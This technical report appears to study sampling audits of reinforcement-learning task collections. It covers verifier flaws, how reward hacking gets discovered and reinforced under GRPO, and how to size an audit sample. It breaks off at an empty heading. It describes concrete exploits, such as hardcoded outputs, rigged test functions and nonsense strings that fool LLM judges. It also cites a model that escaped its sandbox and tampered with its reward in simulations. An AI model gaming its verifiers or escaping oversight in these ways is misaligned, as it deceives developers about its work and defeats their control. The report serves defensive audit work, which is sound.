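# Statistical power of sampling audits over large reinforcement-learning task collections

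## What a sampling audit of training tasks is

In a sampling audit of training tasks, inspectors closely examine a random sample of the tasks used to train an AI model and use what they find to draw a conclusion about the rest. Accountants check invoices this way, and manufacturers check batches of parts. The tasks belong to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model attempts problems and a computer scores the attempts. A collection can hold tens of thousands of tasks, some with faulty scoring, and inspecting one closely can take an engineer a good part of an hour.

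### How training on scored tasks works

A task consists of a problem, a working environment and a verifier. The problem may be an equation to solve or a bug to fix. The working environment is whatever the model needs for its attempt, such as a sealed-off computer containing the faulty program. The verifier is the tests, program or second model that decides whether an attempt earns reward. Engineers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a source of attempts, each with a probability that training changes. One attempt by the policy at one task is an episode, which many technical reports call a rollout.

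*INTELLECT-3*, the technical report by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues on an open model with 106 billion parameters, describes a typical cycle. In each training step, the software draws 256 tasks, and the policy attempts each one 16 times. The verifier scores every attempt, and the software then subtracts the average score for that task's 16 attempts from each score. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt ends up with 0.75 and each failing one with −0.25. An update to the model's parameters then makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing ones less likely, and the next step starts from the slightly changed policy. When all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Senghaas and colleagues filter out such groups.

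Verifiers vary considerably even within that one run. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. For short programming problems, the software runs the submitted program on up to 15 test cases. For repairs to real software, it runs the project's own test suite and checks whether the right tests have changed from failing to passing. Other developers use a language model as the judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, describes a stage in which a separate model checks answers in mathematics and science. In every case the score stands in for the developer's own judgement of the attempt, which can affect the update only through that score.

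### Flaws, and the opposite error

A task might ask for a program that gives the number of days in any month of any year, and its verifier might run two tests: January 2025 (31 days) and April 2025 (30 days). A program that answers 31 for January and 30 for every other month would pass both tests and earn full reward, even though it is wrong for seven of the twelve months.

This task has a flaw, meaning a defect that lets an attempt earn reward without doing what the task asks. An attempt that earns reward through a flaw is an exploit. Neither word implies intent. The program about months earns the same reward whether the policy worked out what the tests cover or wrote sloppy code. This behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines as exploiting imperfections in the reward signal to score highly without accomplishing the intended task.

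Real exploits can look just as mundane. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined attempts that had passed their tests and that developers had then used to train a coding model. One attempt produced a registry of lexers (components that split source code into its parts) that loaded only 400 of the 589 it should have. Rajan defines a software exploit in a way that a computer can check, as a change that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. The check is approximate because two correct programs can differ in the order or format of their output.

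A verifier can also make the opposite error and reject correct work. Senghaas and colleagues found this in mathematics, where the program that compares final answers rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct ones. They had a second model recheck every answer the program marked wrong. Rajan cites an audit by OpenAI of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, which found that at least 59.4 percent of 138 hard tasks reject correct solutions. Such a task wastes attempts and can even train the policy away from good work, but it does not reward bad work, so it does not count as a flaw in the sense used here.

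Inspectors submit correct solutions to find wrongful rejections, and wrong solutions to find flaws that let them pass. Fixing one error can cause the other. For example, a second check applied only to rejected answers can change rejections to acceptances but not the reverse, so it removes some wrongful rejections but may let some wrong answers through. A task can also have both errors at once. If its tests reject every honest solution but accept some trick, only exploits earn reward.

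### The size of real collections

INTELLECT-3 trained on a pool of 21,200 mathematics tasks, 8,600 programming tasks, 29,300 science tasks, 11,600 logic puzzles and 2,200 questions that require web research, a total of 72,900, excluding a further set of software-engineering tasks. The charts in the INTELLECT-3 report run to about 600 steps. At 4,096 episodes per step, that is about 2.5 million episodes, or about 34 attempts per task if the run had drawn on all 72,900 equally. The developers dropped tasks that had become too easy, so the remaining tasks received more attempts.

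NVIDIA's 2026 runs are of the same order of magnitude. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage on 37 datasets, again with 256 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, puts that model's total at 1.2 million episodes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* both give a batch size of 8,192. In the Nemotron 3.5 run, the developers moved the model to later stages after 120 steps, or about 983,000 episodes if the 8,192 counts episodes rather than tasks, as the other batch sizes in that part of the report do. One later stage, for reasoning, had 25,600 tasks but only 80 steps of 256 tasks each. If no task came up twice, four fifths of them received 16 attempts each and the rest received none.

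Some collections are much smaller. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started one stage with 10,000 tool-use tasks and kept about 2,000, after removing those that no model in its trials passed and those that the policy solved reliably or never. *LegoEnv* (2026) gave each task 16 attempts over a run of 252 steps.

In these reports, "environment" can mean the surroundings of one task or a program that serves thousands, so the number of environments does not indicate the number of tasks. The mathematics environment of INTELLECT-3 holds all 21,200 mathematics tasks, while the 10,000 tasks behind *Rufus-Air* are spread across 1,000 environments.

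### What close inspection costs

An engineer inspects a task closely by reading the problem and the verifier, running the reference solution, and writing and running wrong solutions that might pass. If one of these passes, the verifier is not necessarily faulty, because the solution may be correct after all. When Rajan had a language model write cheating patches without showing it the reference solution, 31 percent of the patches that passed were the reference solution.

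Figures for the human labour involved are scarce. Rajan cites one from the second version of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, whose maintainers repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 33 minutes per task in the benchmark. At that pace, 10,000 tasks would take about 5,500 hours, roughly three years' work for one engineer, and the 72,900 tasks of INTELLECT-3 would take about 40,000 hours. These estimates are probably too high for inspection alone, since the 404 hours included repairs and a logic puzzle is quicker to check than a change to a large program. Even if inspection took a quarter of the time, few teams would check every task in a collection they keep changing.

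Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company's review of its training environments fell behind. Over successive models, Anthropic had expanded a few classifiers into a system that automatically checked every environment before and during training runs. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than the system could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use, a figure that covers broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as flaws. In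 some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

Exploitable training environments can lead to harmful behavior as well as wasted computing time. In an experiment, Anthropic trained one of its larger models on 80 real environments that the company knew were exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated companies' systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function.

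The post is Anthropic's own account, published a month after the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It gives neither the number of environments nor the hours of review. Still, a developer has little to gain from admitting that it could not keep up. Deng and colleagues cite the admission as a sign that review and repair can remain a bottleneck after detection, but they add no measurements of their own on this point, so their citation should not count as separate evidence. Anthropic's shortage was partly one of human attention, which a sampling audit is a way to ration.

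### An invented example

The collection and training run below are invented. All later calculations use them, because fixed numbers make the arithmetic of these audits easier to follow.

| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the collection | 10,000 |
| Tasks with a flaw | 100 |
| Flaw rate (share of tasks with a flaw) | 1 percent |
| Training steps | 1,000 |
| Tasks per step | 256 |
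| Attempts at each of those tasks | 16 |
| Episodes per step | 4,096 |
| Episodes in the whole run | 4,096,000 |
| Average attempts per task over the run | about 410 |

The example uses the same batch as INTELLECT-3 and *Nemotron 3 Super*. Its flaw rate is a round number; Rajan's own audits range from no exploitable task among 61 to more than half of 49. The example differs most from the published runs in attempts per task, about 410 against the 34 or 16 worked out above, because it combines a fairly small collection with a long run. This makes it a severe case for how often a given flaw comes up in training, but it doesn't affect the size of an audit sample, which depends on the collection and not on how long the developers train.

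### Three questions for an audit

People can use an audit to learn whether a collection contains any flaws, how common flaws are, or which tasks have them. Those who commission one often want to know which tasks are flawed but request a sample, which is much better suited to answering the first two questions.

One confirmed exploit is enough to show that a collection contains a flaw, but a clean sample is weaker evidence that it contains none. If a single task among 10,000 had a flaw, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. Auditors therefore choose a design rate, the lowest flaw rate they want to be reasonably sure of noticing, and inspect enough tasks to probably find at least one flaw if the true rate is that high. The power of the audit is the probability of finding at least one flaw at that rate.

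The share of flawed tasks in a random sample estimates the share in the whole collection. If the sample is a small part of the collection, the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on how many tasks the auditors inspect. A sample of 300 is nearly as informative about 100,000 tasks as about 10,000, just as polling a large country takes little more effort than polling a small one.

A small sample is not enough to find all the flawed tasks. Auditors who inspect a random 3 percent of a collection will find, on average, 3 percent of its flawed tasks, and fewer if they overlook some. In the invented example, a sample of 300 contains on average three of the 100 flawed tasks. If one of those three flaws is in code that several tasks share, it may lead the auditors to others like it, but a full list requires checking every task, which at this scale has to be done by machine. If the auditors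 repair only those three tasks, the flaw rate falls from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. The other 97 flawed tasks stay in the collection, and the policy will attempt each of them about 410 times over the run.

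## How a flaw in one percent of tasks is found and reinforced

A flaw in a training task has no effect until the policy exploits it and the verifier rewards the attempt. Training must then make such attempts more likely, in competition with everything else that earns reward. In the invented example, where 100 of the 10,000 tasks have a flaw, the policy will almost certainly find all but the rarest exploits. It is less clear whether training would then reinforce them, because in nearly every experiment on this question, all or most tasks had the flaw.

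### The first rewarded exploit

If the software draws all tasks equally often, 40,960 of the 4,096,000 episodes fall on flawed tasks. Suppose each of these episodes has the same small chance p of being a rewarded exploit, and the policy learns nothing during the run. The run will then contain 40,960 × p rewarded exploits on average. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^40,960.

| Chance of a rewarded exploit per episode on a flawed task | Expected rewarded exploits in the run | Probability of at least one | Average wait for the first |
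|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | nearly 100 percent | 24 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 98 percent | 244 steps |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 34 percent | 2,441 steps (the run has 1,000) |

For a given average chance of an exploit per attempt, it matters little how that chance varies between flawed tasks. If one of the 100 flawed tasks is exploited in one attempt in 100 and the others never are, the average is still 1 in 10,000, and the policy still has about a 98 percent probability of finding an exploit. The length of the run matters more. With 34 attempts per task, as in INTELLECT-3, instead of 410, the 100 flawed tasks would receive 3,400 attempts, and the probability would fall to 29 percent.

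The few published rates fall within the table's range. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small language model before any reinforcement learning. Of these, 19 matched at least one of 14 known tricks for fooling a verifier, or about 1 in 9,200. In April 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, counted 2 exploits in about 10,000 attempts at programming problems by a model that had barely begun fine-tuning. Each problem had a deliberate flaw and came with a hint about it. Both rates cover tricks the researchers already knew, so they give little information about flaws nobody has thought of.

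A developer can try to measure p by sampling the policy before training, but the rarer the exploits, the more attempts this takes. If n attempts contain no exploit, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the chance is below about 3/n. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts, all at tasks that have the flaw. Since the developer doesn't know which tasks those are, the attempts would have to cover the whole collection. In the invented example, that means 3 million attempts, nearly as many as in the training run. Someone would also have to check the attempts for exploits that the verifier misses.

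EleutherAI tried to estimate the exploit rate with a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and scaled the result down by how unlikely the model was to have written those words itself. At the first checkpoint the estimate was about 3 in a billion, while the rate measured by plain counting was about 100,000 times as high. The estimate was too low because the added words all pointed to deliberate cheating, whereas most early exploits looked like accidents. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits found had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. Later, when exploits had become common, under 17 percent lacked such a word. This model learned from examples of exploits and not from reward, so its learning curve may not apply to reinforcement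 learning. Early accidents probably occur there too, since sloppy code can pass a weak test whatever the training method.

### Why a rare success counts for so much

Most of the experiments discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which performs the subtraction described for INTELLECT-3 and then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the group-normalised advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt's text.

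If k of 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is k/16 and the standard deviation is the square root of (k/16)(1 − k/16). Each rewarded attempt then has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k), and each unrewarded one has −√(k/(16 − k)).

| Rewarded attempts in a group of 16 | Advantage of each rewarded attempt | Advantage of each unrewarded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
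| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A lone success in a group of 16 attempts lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the group's mean. (The figure is 3.75 in software that divides by 15 instead of 16 when estimating the standard deviation.) The formula does not depend on how an attempt earned its reward. On a task that the policy solves honestly in 11 of 16 attempts, an exploit is the twelfth success and gets an advantage of 0.58, the same as each honest solution. On a task that the policy can't solve, the exploit is the only success and gets 3.87. Without it, all 16 attempts would have failed and the task would have contributed nothing to the update. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as in INTELLECT-3, narrows the gap, but the lone exploit still gets the larger advantage, 0.94 against 0.25.

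Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with 12 pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair differed only in their problems. The model initially solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Accepted exploits had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that they had on easy ones. The two sets also drew on problem sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

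Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, found trouble with very easy tasks as well. Its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that wrote short texts under formal rules, such as using no commas, with a hidden reward for the word "silver". Half of the model's texts contained the word after 38 steps when it had to meet every rule at once, which it hardly ever managed, and after 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted. This took 77 steps when seven rules counted and the model could keep improving at them. In the first two cases, all texts scored about the same on the rules, so the hidden word was the main cause of differences in reward.

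The result for easy tasks depends on that design, because the word earned a bonus on top of the reward for the task. With a pass-or-fail verifier, an exploit on a task that the policy always solves is not reinforced, because all 16 attempts score 1 and every advantage is zero. The concern in the invented example is therefore the hard tasks. Deng and colleagues report a related effect: when they presented the easy tasks first, reward hacking took over earlier than under many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard tasks late in training, where honest successes are too rare to compete with exploits that the policy has already found.

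### From one task to the others

In the invented example, each task comes up about 26 times in the run, or once every 39 steps on average, with dozens of updates on other tasks in between. A policy that had to learn every exploit separately on every task would therefore have few chances to do so. But the policy uses the same parameters for all tasks, so an update on one task can also make an exploit more likely on others, in which case it spreads faster.

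Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 combinations of model, task order and settings. They estimated this influence by fitting a simulator to a small number of the runs. In the simulator, attempts at one problem shift the probability of honest and dishonest solutions on all the others. They then ranked the problems by how much an exploit on each one encouraged exploits on the rest. The three highest-ranked problems all involved crude shortcuts. In one, the submitted program was supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid, but returned memorised results for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Such programs were not the most frequent failures at the start, but they came to dominate training. The ranking depends on a fitted model, which is weaker evidence than removing the problems and training again.

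The extent of this spread also depends on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then gave them problems open to 13 other kinds. When not prompted to look for flaws, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about a quarter of these problems, and Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5 percent.

Once an exploit starts to spread, its use can grow rapidly. In Prime Intellect's runs, the secret word went from almost no texts to about half of them in roughly 20 steps. Each time the exploit is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it again. This effect is strongest when about half of the attempts in a group contain the exploit, because scores within the group then differ most. When every attempt contains it, all advantages are zero again, so the reward can't move the model back toward honest work.

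### Exposure, and what it predicts

Lyu and colleagues combine these quantities in a single figure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step before training has changed the policy. They call it exposure. For a collection in which only some tasks have the flaw, it can be written as:

exposure = episodes per step × share of episodes on flawed tasks × chance that the policy tries the exploit there × chance that the verifier accepts it

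This report adds the share of episodes on flawed tasks to Lyu and colleagues' formula, and no experiment has tested the formula with this term. The share is measured over episodes rather than tasks, so a flawed task that the software draws twice as often counts twice as much. In the invented example, if the policy tries an exploit once in 1,000 episodes on flawed tasks and the verifier always accepts it, the exposure is 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 1, or 0.041 per step. A developer who sets a tolerable exposure can calculate the corresponding flaw rate, and from that the sample size an audit needs.

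Lyu and colleagues tested their version on verifiers that were themselves language models. Such a judge compares an answer with the reference solution, and some judges accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 such patterns, and how often the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced each one. The policy naturally produced the patterns too rarely for training to reinforce them, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained them in varying amounts. They then trained it in 36 main runs using seven judges, with 300 steps of 256 episodes per run.

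An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was first in only 6, and the pattern the policy produced most often was first in only 2. The policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for an exploit before it took hold, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. The researchers also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training and got nine right.

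In all three hard-problem runs, the policy exploited a judge that was 97.9 percent accurate on ordinary answers. It exploited a related judge, which was 93.3 percent accurate, in only one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted the nonsense patterns more often. A low overall error rate in an audit is therefore poor protection if the policy tends to produce the answers that the judge still gets wrong.

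The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three policies and, in the main runs, the nonsense patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Independent work still supports the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on verifier errors, reports that Egashira and colleagues planted exploitable errors in arithmetic tasks and found that the loss of accuracy followed the policy's initial rate of producing the trigger multiplied by the advantage the trigger earned.

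Patterns with exposures below 1.92 can still take hold. In three of the ten further runs, patterns with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 later displaced the first winner because the judge accepted them more often. The main runs also stopped at step 300. Exploits took hold at a step roughly proportional to one over exposure, and if that relation continued to step 1,000, an exposure of about 0.3 would be enough. Prime Intellect recorded a rise from an even lower exposure when it rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The word initially appeared in 0.16 percent of texts, or about 0.2 per batch of 128, and by step 100 it appeared in 47.7 percent. The initial figure is uncertain, because a single appearance in 640 texts would give 0.16 percent.

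Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify goes further than its data, since even the rarest word was more common than any of the exploits in the table at the start of this section. The company's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was also 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues. Exposure seems useful for ranking flaws within one run but unreliable for comparing how quickly hacking develops in different runs. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more at the outset could take longer to reach the point where half of its attempts were hacks. That point also shifted with the learning rate, the order of tasks and the number of attempts per task, and it varied by chance between runs with identical settings.

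### From most tasks to one percent

In all these experiments, the loophole was open on most or all tasks. It was present in every problem in Deng and colleagues' 325 runs and in every text in Prime Intellect's. Six of Lyu and colleagues' further runs used only two patterns, and in those the judge accepted the winning pattern on 61 to 90 percent of problems. In the invented example, the loophole is open on one percent of tasks, and applying these results to it raises two difficulties.

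Lyu and colleagues' 1.92 rewarded exploits came from steps of 256 episodes, whereas the invented example has 4,096 episodes per step. It is unclear whether the number of rewarded exploits per step matters or their share of the batch. If the number matters, the example reaches 1.92 when 4.7 percent of the attempts at flawed tasks are rewarded exploits. If the share matters, the example needs about 31 per step, because 1.92 in 256 is 0.75 percent. Only 41 episodes per step fall on flawed tasks, so three quarters of them would have to be rewarded exploits before training had encouraged any. Training would then hardly ever make exploits of a flaw in one percent of tasks more common.

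How strongly training reinforces an exploit probably depends on both the share of the batch that exploits make up and their number, with the balance between the two depending on the learning rate. The software averages the update over the batch, so the same two exploits carry less weight in a larger batch. However, hacking took over earlier when Deng and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 and kept the number of problems per step the same. At 64 attempts, this quadruples the number of exploits per step without changing their share of the batch. Part of the reason may be that more attempts find a rare exploit sooner, which doesn't show how strongly the update reinforces it afterwards.

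The other difficulty is that the exploit fails on the remaining 99 percent of tasks. Suppose the policy earns reward in 20 percent of its attempts at every task, so that a rewarded attempt has an advantage of 2 and an unrewarded one −0.5. If the policy tries the exploit 100 times, spread evenly over the collection, one try has an advantage of 2 and the other 99 have −0.5 each. The total is −47.5, so training will discourage the exploit. In general, a behaviour becomes more common only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average attempt. In one run, for example, Lyu and colleagues expected a pattern that the judge accepted on 30 percent of problems to become more common, but the judge accepted 26 percent of all answers anyway, and the pattern did not spread.

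No published experiment appears to have varied the share of flawed tasks with a real language model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) comes closest, with a small experiment on 64 single-digit multiplication tasks. Its model had about 100,000 parameters, few enough that the researchers could compute the probability of every possible answer. On each task, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many tasks shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

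Before training, an average of 12.8 percent of each task's rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one task, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 tasks, the share after training averaged 16 percent, though individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. The pattern was clearer under GRPO, where wrong answers accepted on fewer than about a quarter of the tasks became less common and more widely accepted ones became more common. The number of tasks that accepted a wrong answer stopped mattering when each task had its own copy of the model, which shows that the effect depends on shared parameters. When tasks share parameters, each task that rejects a wrong answer makes it less likely on the others too.

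In a further variation, the verifier accepted one wrong answer on some tasks and none on the rest, like a collection that mixes flawed and sound tasks. With half the tasks flawed, the model ended up hacking less than a control with separate parameters for each task. This suggests that exploitation of a flaw in one percent of tasks would tend to die out. The evidence is thin, however, because an exploit here is a fixed two-digit answer, whereas a language model can use one way of cheating in many different forms across tasks. Whether wrong answers became more or less common also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers that worked on only a single task became more common, while accuracy collapsed.

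Li and colleagues' analysis also indicates when an exploit of a rare flaw could still grow. To a first approximation, growth depends on where the policy produces the wrong answer, not on the share of tasks that accept it. If the policy tries an exploit mainly on tasks where it works, rejections elsewhere are rare and do little to suppress it. This could happen if flawed tasks share a recognisable feature, such as a particular test framework. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent exploited the verifier during reinforcement learning in search scenarios, where success takes only a single action that writes something. The agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which led the language model acting as judge to accept wrong results. Search is one of several capabilities in the benchmark, so the exploit grew without working everywhere,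 though it presumably worked on far more than one percent of the tasks.

An exploit can also survive if it doesn't reduce the reward on sound tasks. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, some attempts contained both a correct solution and a rigged test function. A sound verifier would reward such an attempt for the solution, so training would not discourage the rigging. Exploits can also survive in very hard collections, because when all 16 attempts at a sound task fail, every advantage is zero and a failed exploit goes unpunished. Finally, different flaws may reward the same habit. If weak tests on 100 unrelated tasks all accept code that handles only the obvious cases, each task reinforces careless coding, which may not look like an exploit.

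*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles whose test file the model could rewrite. The models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which 1.2 percent cheated. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two models reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent. The 1.2 percent is a share of example solutions, not of flawed tasks, since every puzzle had the flaw. The cheating examples made the policy more likely to try the exploit. When the researchers raised the share of cheating examples to 5, 10 and 20 percent in a smaller set, hacking generally started earlier at the higher shares. The 100 flawed tasks in the invented example are therefore more dangerous if earlier training has already taught the policy to cheat.

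### Runs that flawed verifiers barely harmed

Models often don't learn to exploit a loophole, even when it is open on every task. Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without the earlier fine-tuning, only two learned to exploit the test file; the others got better at the puzzles. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation within 300 steps in three control runs whose fine-tuning data contained no nonsense patterns. In another control run, the policy produced only 5 of the patterns in 76,800 attempts, against a judge that it exploited easily in other runs.

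EleutherAI had similar trouble getting models to hack on about 750 programming problems, each with a deliberately exploitable verifier and a hint. The researchers varied the training method, the mix of exploits and the settings, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. A fair number of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed incomplete tests.

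These results agree with the discovery arithmetic more than they contradict it. The models were small or mid-sized, and their runs were short. At an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes, a run of 76,800 episodes would produce about 8 exploits if every task had the flaw, far fewer than the 234 rewards that preceded the fastest take-off in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. More capable models may try exploits more often. Anthropic reports that hacks appeared in its production environments faster than it could fix them, which suggests that low natural rates can't be relied on.

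Other studies have tested how much reward error training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems and inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20 percent of groups inverted, the final score stayed within one percentage point of training with correct results, although the uncertainty at 20 percent leaves room for a loss of nearly three points. Training tolerates these errors because inverting a group's results turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens in 20 percent of groups, the average advantage is 0.8A − 0.2A, or 0.6A, so the update is weaker but still points in the right direction.

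In that experiment the software chose the inverted groups afresh each time, so a wrong answer that earned reward on one visit would usually fail on the next, whereas a flawed task rewards the same wrong answer on every visit. Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors do not represent such persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, whose errors depend on what the answer looks like, the true score peaked at 0.704, against 0.900 with real tests, and then fell while the judge's scores rose. That was a single run, and it doesn't prove that the policy exploited the judge. Still, the fact that training tolerated 20 percent random error is not a reason to accept flaws in one percent of tasks.

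Zhang (2026) provides evidence on ordinary persistent flaws. This preregistered study, whose analysis was fixed in advance, compared training on leaky test suites with training on hardened ones. According to Li and colleagues, the wrong programs that earned reward after training were ones the model had already been writing before, and they did not become more frequent on individual tasks. The gaps in those test suites differed from task to task, so the study is probably the closest published parallel to scattered flaws in a real collection. It suggests that many such flaws are fairly harmless on their own.

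A flaw can do more harm when it accepts the same wrong answer across many tasks. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that each removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One repair removed a wrong answer that worked on every task, and the other removed wrong answers that each worked on a single task. After training, the model's probability of answering correctly was 98.7 percent under the first repair and 90.9 percent under the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's own scores stayed above 97 percent under both repairs, so someone watching the reward would not have noticed the difference. An auditor who confirms a flaw should therefore also check whether the policy already produces the same wrong answer on other tasks, and whether their verifiers accept it.

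## Choosing the flaw rate to detect and computing the sample size

An auditor can confirm a flaw only after drawing a task that has one. The number of tasks this takes depends mostly on how rare the flaws are, so planning starts with choosing the design rate, which is the flaw rate the audit should be able to detect. The sample size then follows from a short calculation. Choosing the design rate is harder because it depends on how many rewarded exploits a training run can tolerate.

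For simplicity, the formulas below assume that auditors recognise every flaw in the tasks they inspect. This is optimistic, and a later correction for missed flaws relaxes it. The formulas also assume a simple random sample, in which every possible set of n tasks is equally likely to be chosen. In practice, this means using a random-number generator to select from a complete list of tasks. Martin, Meek and Willeberg (1987), in *Veterinary Epidemiology*, warn that without a formal random procedure, nobody can quantify the confidence that a clean sample provides. Auditors who pick tasks that look suspicious may find more flaws, but if they find none, the formulas don't apply.

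### From a flaw rate to a sample size

Let f be the flaw rate. A task drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − f. If the collection is so large that removing a few tasks hardly changes the mix, n tasks are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n, and the power of the audit is the remaining probability:

power = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With flaws in 1 percent of tasks, a sample of 100 contains one flawed task on average, but its power is only 63 percent, because some samples contain two or three and many contain none. A sample of 200 has a power of 87 percent. To reach 95 percent, the auditors need (1 − f)^n to be at most 0.05, and taking logarithms gives:

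n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For f = 0.01, the sample size is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 tasks. Inspecting them would take about 164 hours at 33 minutes per task, the figure worked out earlier from SWE-bench Pro.

The formula can be approximated without a calculator. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is almost exactly −f, so n is about 3/f. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, describe it as inspecting enough items to expect at least three bad ones. If the expected number is three, the chance of seeing none is about e^−3, or 5 percent. The rule gives 300 tasks for a flaw rate of 1 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent, both slightly more than the formula gives.

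### The exact size for a finite collection

Auditors do not inspect the same task twice, so each sound task they remove slightly raises the share of flawed tasks among the rest. In a collection of N tasks of which D have a flaw, the first task is sound with probability (N − D)/N. If it is sound, the second is sound with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the first n fractions gives the exact probability that a sample of n tasks contains no flawed ones. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. A computer can try successive values of n until the probability falls below 0.05.

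Aslam and colleagues point out that one can also calculate the same probability from the side of the flawed tasks. Any given flawed task escapes inspection with probability 1 − n/N. If one has escaped, the next must be among the N − 1 remaining tasks, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). The probability that all D escape is therefore a product of only D factors, with denominators running from N down to N − D + 1. Replacing all of those denominators by their average, N − (D − 1)/2, and solving for n gives a formula that fits on one line:

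n = [1 − 0.05^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2]

Martin and colleagues give this formula and credit it to Cannon and Roe (1982), a manual on sampling in livestock disease surveys. Aslam and colleagues derived it separately, for checking election results against paper ballots. They proved that it never gives too small a sample, and in their tests it was never more than one too large. One of them, Rivest, had published an earlier version in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006), which leaves out the averaging and gives 296 for the invented example. With the averaging, the calculation is 0.02951 × 9,950.5, or 293.7, so the auditors need 294 tasks.

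| Flawed tasks among 10,000 | Flaw rate | Sample by the simple formula | Exact sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 percent | 59 | 59 |
| 200 | 2 percent | 149 | 148 |
| 100 | 1 percent | 299 | 294 |
| 50 | 0.5 percent | 598 | 581 |
| 10 | 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 9,500 |

All the sample sizes in the table give 95 percent power. The simple formula is good enough for flaw rates down to about 0.5 percent. Below that, it gives noticeably oversized samples because it allows the same task to be drawn repeatedly. For a single flawed task, it gives a sample three times the size of the collection. The exact sample size in that case is 95 percent of the collection, because the chance of including a particular task equals the fraction of tasks inspected.

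### When the size of the collection matters

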